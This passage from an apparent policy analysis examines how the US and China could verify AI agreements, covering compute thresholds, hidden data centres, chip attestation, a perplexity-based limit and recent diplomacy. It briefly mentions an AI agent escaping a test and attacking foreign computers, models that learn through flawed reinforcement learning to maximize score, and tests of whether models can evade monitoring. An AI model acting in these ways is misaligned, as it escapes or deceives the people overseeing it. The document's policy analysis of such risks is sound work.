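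The secretariat would have to work fast. If data centres run at 40% of their chips' peak speed, as in the earlier estimates, Huawei's site near Hohhot would need about 36 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about fourteen times the capacity, would need two and a half days. If the secretariat read the records once a quarter, it could easily learn of either run after somebody had copied the finished model. Daley says that finding out this late would provide information but no warning.

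### Separating proof from secrets

Frequent records give more warning but also reveal more secrets. They could therefore contribute to the spiral Daley fears, in which one side's worry about spying and the other's demands for access increase each other. Better AI increases both effects, because it finds more violations and more secrets in the same data.

Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore whatever else they see. Before anyone relied on a method, a technical body would test what a rival could infer by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but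 it is unknown whether anyone could do so for a whole data centre against a hostile state.

METR's review of Anthropic showed, on a small scale, that an outside reviewer can tell readers who trust it something useful without revealing secrets. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit, though, and a joint secretariat would employ people from both countries, so each side might suspect the other's staff of spying.

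Daley also wants the two countries' experts to test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Methods for AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

### What each method observes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models? Do the models, data and code have the properties claimed for them? Does the declared work account for all the activity at known data centres? Are there hidden data centres? An agreement to give warning depends mostly on the last two questions, plus a check on the size of each declared run, so it needs less access to the models than a rule that every model must pass a safety test.

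The table covers the six kinds of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe, and adds satellites, inventories and inspection. It groups their sixth kind, ordinary intelligence work, with whistleblowers and interviews.

| Method | What it observes | What a rival might learn from it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | Buildings, cooling equipment, power use | Little from satellites, more from utility records | In use, most reliable above about 10 MW |
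| Chip inventories | Who owns how many chips, and where | A country's total computing power | Partial |
| On-site inspection | Hardware, cabling, staff | A site's layout, its weak points and its other work | Precedents in other treaties |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Timing and size of experiments, or more if the security fails | Basic features common, trustworthy versions unfinished |
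| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models and code, if the device leaks | Needs more research and new equipment |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Total computation, and samples of declared work | Training data and code, unless a secure cluster protects them | Unsolved technical problems |
| Staff and intelligence sources | What people inside know | Potentially anything those people know | Available now, with uncertain results |

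In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed record of what it ran, which a verifier can check without reading the program. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But China would have to trust that Nvidia had built no hidden access into its chips, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei. Either country might have to replace chips that nobody could make secure.

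Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because both countries can examine them and fit some of them to existing equipment. A network tap intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. A power meter separately estimates how much computation took place.

Cryptography can help check a declared training run. The developer saves the model at regular points and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The verifier later picks random intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for each on a secure cluster, and compares the results. If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Researchers still need ways to spot code or data designed to fool such a check.

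Checking the declared run doesn't reveal work that the developer left out, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the site's computation. Even if power meters could measure that computation to within 5%, an important model could be trained undetected at a large site. At Huawei's site, 5% of the work done in 90 days is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times what DeepSeek used to train R1.

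A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such proofs could limit what a rival learns from a compliance record, but governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

Human sources need the least preparation. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does, and offering them and their families asylum. The American scheme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But US courts protect informants, while a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk.

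Arms control also offers useful precedents. Treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and a similar clause for data centres would not require either side to reveal anything new. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever used this right. That is discouraging for Daley's fourth step, because inspections would do little to deter a laboratory if no government is willing to request them.

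### How much computing power could stay hidden

Inspectors can't check a data centre they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would become impractical sooner than monitoring known chips or tracking new ones.

A data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 MW, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that hid a site would make their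 job harder.

Chip inventories reduce the number of chips inspectors would have to search for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow, because three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would still need access to China's own chip factories.

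The proposals cap training compute at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach these caps, under the same assumptions as before.

| Training compute | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
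| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A cluster near the limit of what satellites can find would need most of a year to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give spies and whistleblowers time to notice it. It would reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

A compute threshold high enough to verify may be too high to be useful. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. A rule that required notice only above 10²⁶ would have missed most of a leading developer's releases. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch more of them, but a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish an undeclared run of that size in a month.

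### What monitoring of chips would miss

A threshold also becomes less useful as researchers find more efficient methods, many of which require very little equipment to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory usually needs more chips to find out which ones still work at scale.

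Watching researchers might work better for this purpose than watching chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier of AI. His list of 28 measures includes interviews, resident auditors and AI systems that review a laboratory's code and report only violations. Watching researchers will matter less as AI does more of the research, since anyone can copy an AI system and a small one can run on ordinary hardware. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person as closely.

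Models also gain abilities after the large training run that an agreement would cover. A developer can improve a model with reinforcement learning, or give it more computing power to reason before it answers. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign that will need replacing, rather than as a measure of capability.

The biggest gap in verification is how armed forces use a finished model. Records of chip use wouldn't show that an army had connected a model to its air defences, or that a headquarters had used one to plan an attack. A program that guides a drone may need so little training that no threshold would cover it. Notice of large training runs would help most with one of the routes to surprise described earlier, the unreleased frontier model. A rival would know that a large model was coming, and roughly when, but not what it could do.

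Stricter agreements would close some of these gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit DeepSeek's R1 would have broken. It would also monitor training from 10²² FLOP, restrict research on better algorithms and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to prevent human extinction. They accept that it would leak some secrets and require the United States to give up its lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

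### A common measure of capability

If computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, rivals could try to measure capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to do this in November 2026. He proposed that developers set "common limits" that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

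The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

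OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, made this company policy. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. The company says it paused training of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

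Perplexity has an advantage over counting FLOP because it captures improvements that come from more efficient training. But it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models had improved enormously.

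Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which sets their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
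|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the figure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Flawed reinforcement learning can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

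Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,100 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses are 0.91 and 0.71. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text, which none of them could have used in training.

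Kaplan would combine evidence from tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

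This is a dispute between two American companies, and both want some kind of shared standard. Between the United States and China, the harder question is who would check the figures. A single score reveals much less than a log of chip use, which suits Daley's requirement, though OpenAI still considered its own scores commercially sensitive. But a laboratory could report a false score. To check it, an inspector would have to run the unreleased model, the secret the laboratory most wants to protect, on text the laboratory had never seen.

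### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Confidence-building measures require much less. They are promises to tell a rival about actions it might otherwise misread. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A government could likewise announce an exercise with autonomous drones, or report that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test and was attacking foreign computers.

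This kind of warning is most useful after an accident, when the victim has to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. An attacker could also send one to excuse a real attack. The warning will be more convincing if it contains something the recipient can check, such as the addresses of the computers involved and a way to block them.

The United States and China have reached agreements on AI, but only on paper. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

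China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A summit in Washington followed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

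In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without named staff or an agreed definition of an incident, the channel may not work when needed.

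Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

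Even in Bessent's version, outsiders could not verify the promise. The same software can recommend a target to an officer or attack it without approval, and satellite images can't show which setting a unit has chosen. The promise also doesn't define "major" or limit capability. It could still have some value if each army writes it into its orders and trains its officers to follow them.

Chinese experts describe fairly modest aims. A Fudan University (2026) commentary on the May summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and says the meeting gave AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two sides could exchange experience on issues such as youth employment. He thought discussing chip exports separately might improve the atmosphere.

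Keeping the subjects apart has proved difficult. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its statement after the summit, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

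Talks may be useful even if they produce no agreement. Former US officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks about AI safety give the US government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn the same things about the United States, so both governments have a reason to send careful delegates who say little.

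### The case against any agreement

Some American strategists think Washington shouldn't negotiate limits on AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would want such limits. The first is that it would cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. The second is that China is behind, so anything that slows everyone else down helps it catch up.

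They also think verification is close to impossible. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find no change in what its owner possesses. They want the United States to deny China chips, factory equipment, software and cloud services for as long as it can, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section of the article, which contains most of the argument about verification.)

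The risk of cheating is a much stronger argument against a cap than against an agreement to give warning. If China broke a cap, the United States might lose its lead by obeying it, whereas if China hid a training run under a warning agreement, American companies could carry on as before. Giving notice of its own runs and receiving none in return would be a real loss for the United States, but it already reveals a good deal through its press, investors and company announcements, so China, as the more secretive country, would have more to disclose.

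The history they cite is less discouraging than they suggest. They note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars and did nothing about it. Monitoring had worked in that case, but enforcement had failed. An agreement meant only to provide warning would have succeeded, although a warning is of little use to a government that won't act on it.

Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal depends on some of the same facts as verification. They argue that the United States can deny China advanced AI because a few companies control the essential equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same concentration to track new chips. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how chips and cloud services have reached Chinese customers despite American controls. Those leaks would weaken an inventory of chips, and they also weaken a policy of denial.

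An American slowdown would not necessarily help China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans by copying outputs, reading research and adopting proven methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

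ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't support a treaty, however, because if it is right, the United States could slow down without China's agreement and still stay ahead. Dodge and Hochberg's view of the leader's motives is also well founded, and Daley's own conditions imply the same. An American government that expects a lasting, decisive lead will see no reason to announce its training runs to Beijing, however well the monitoring works.
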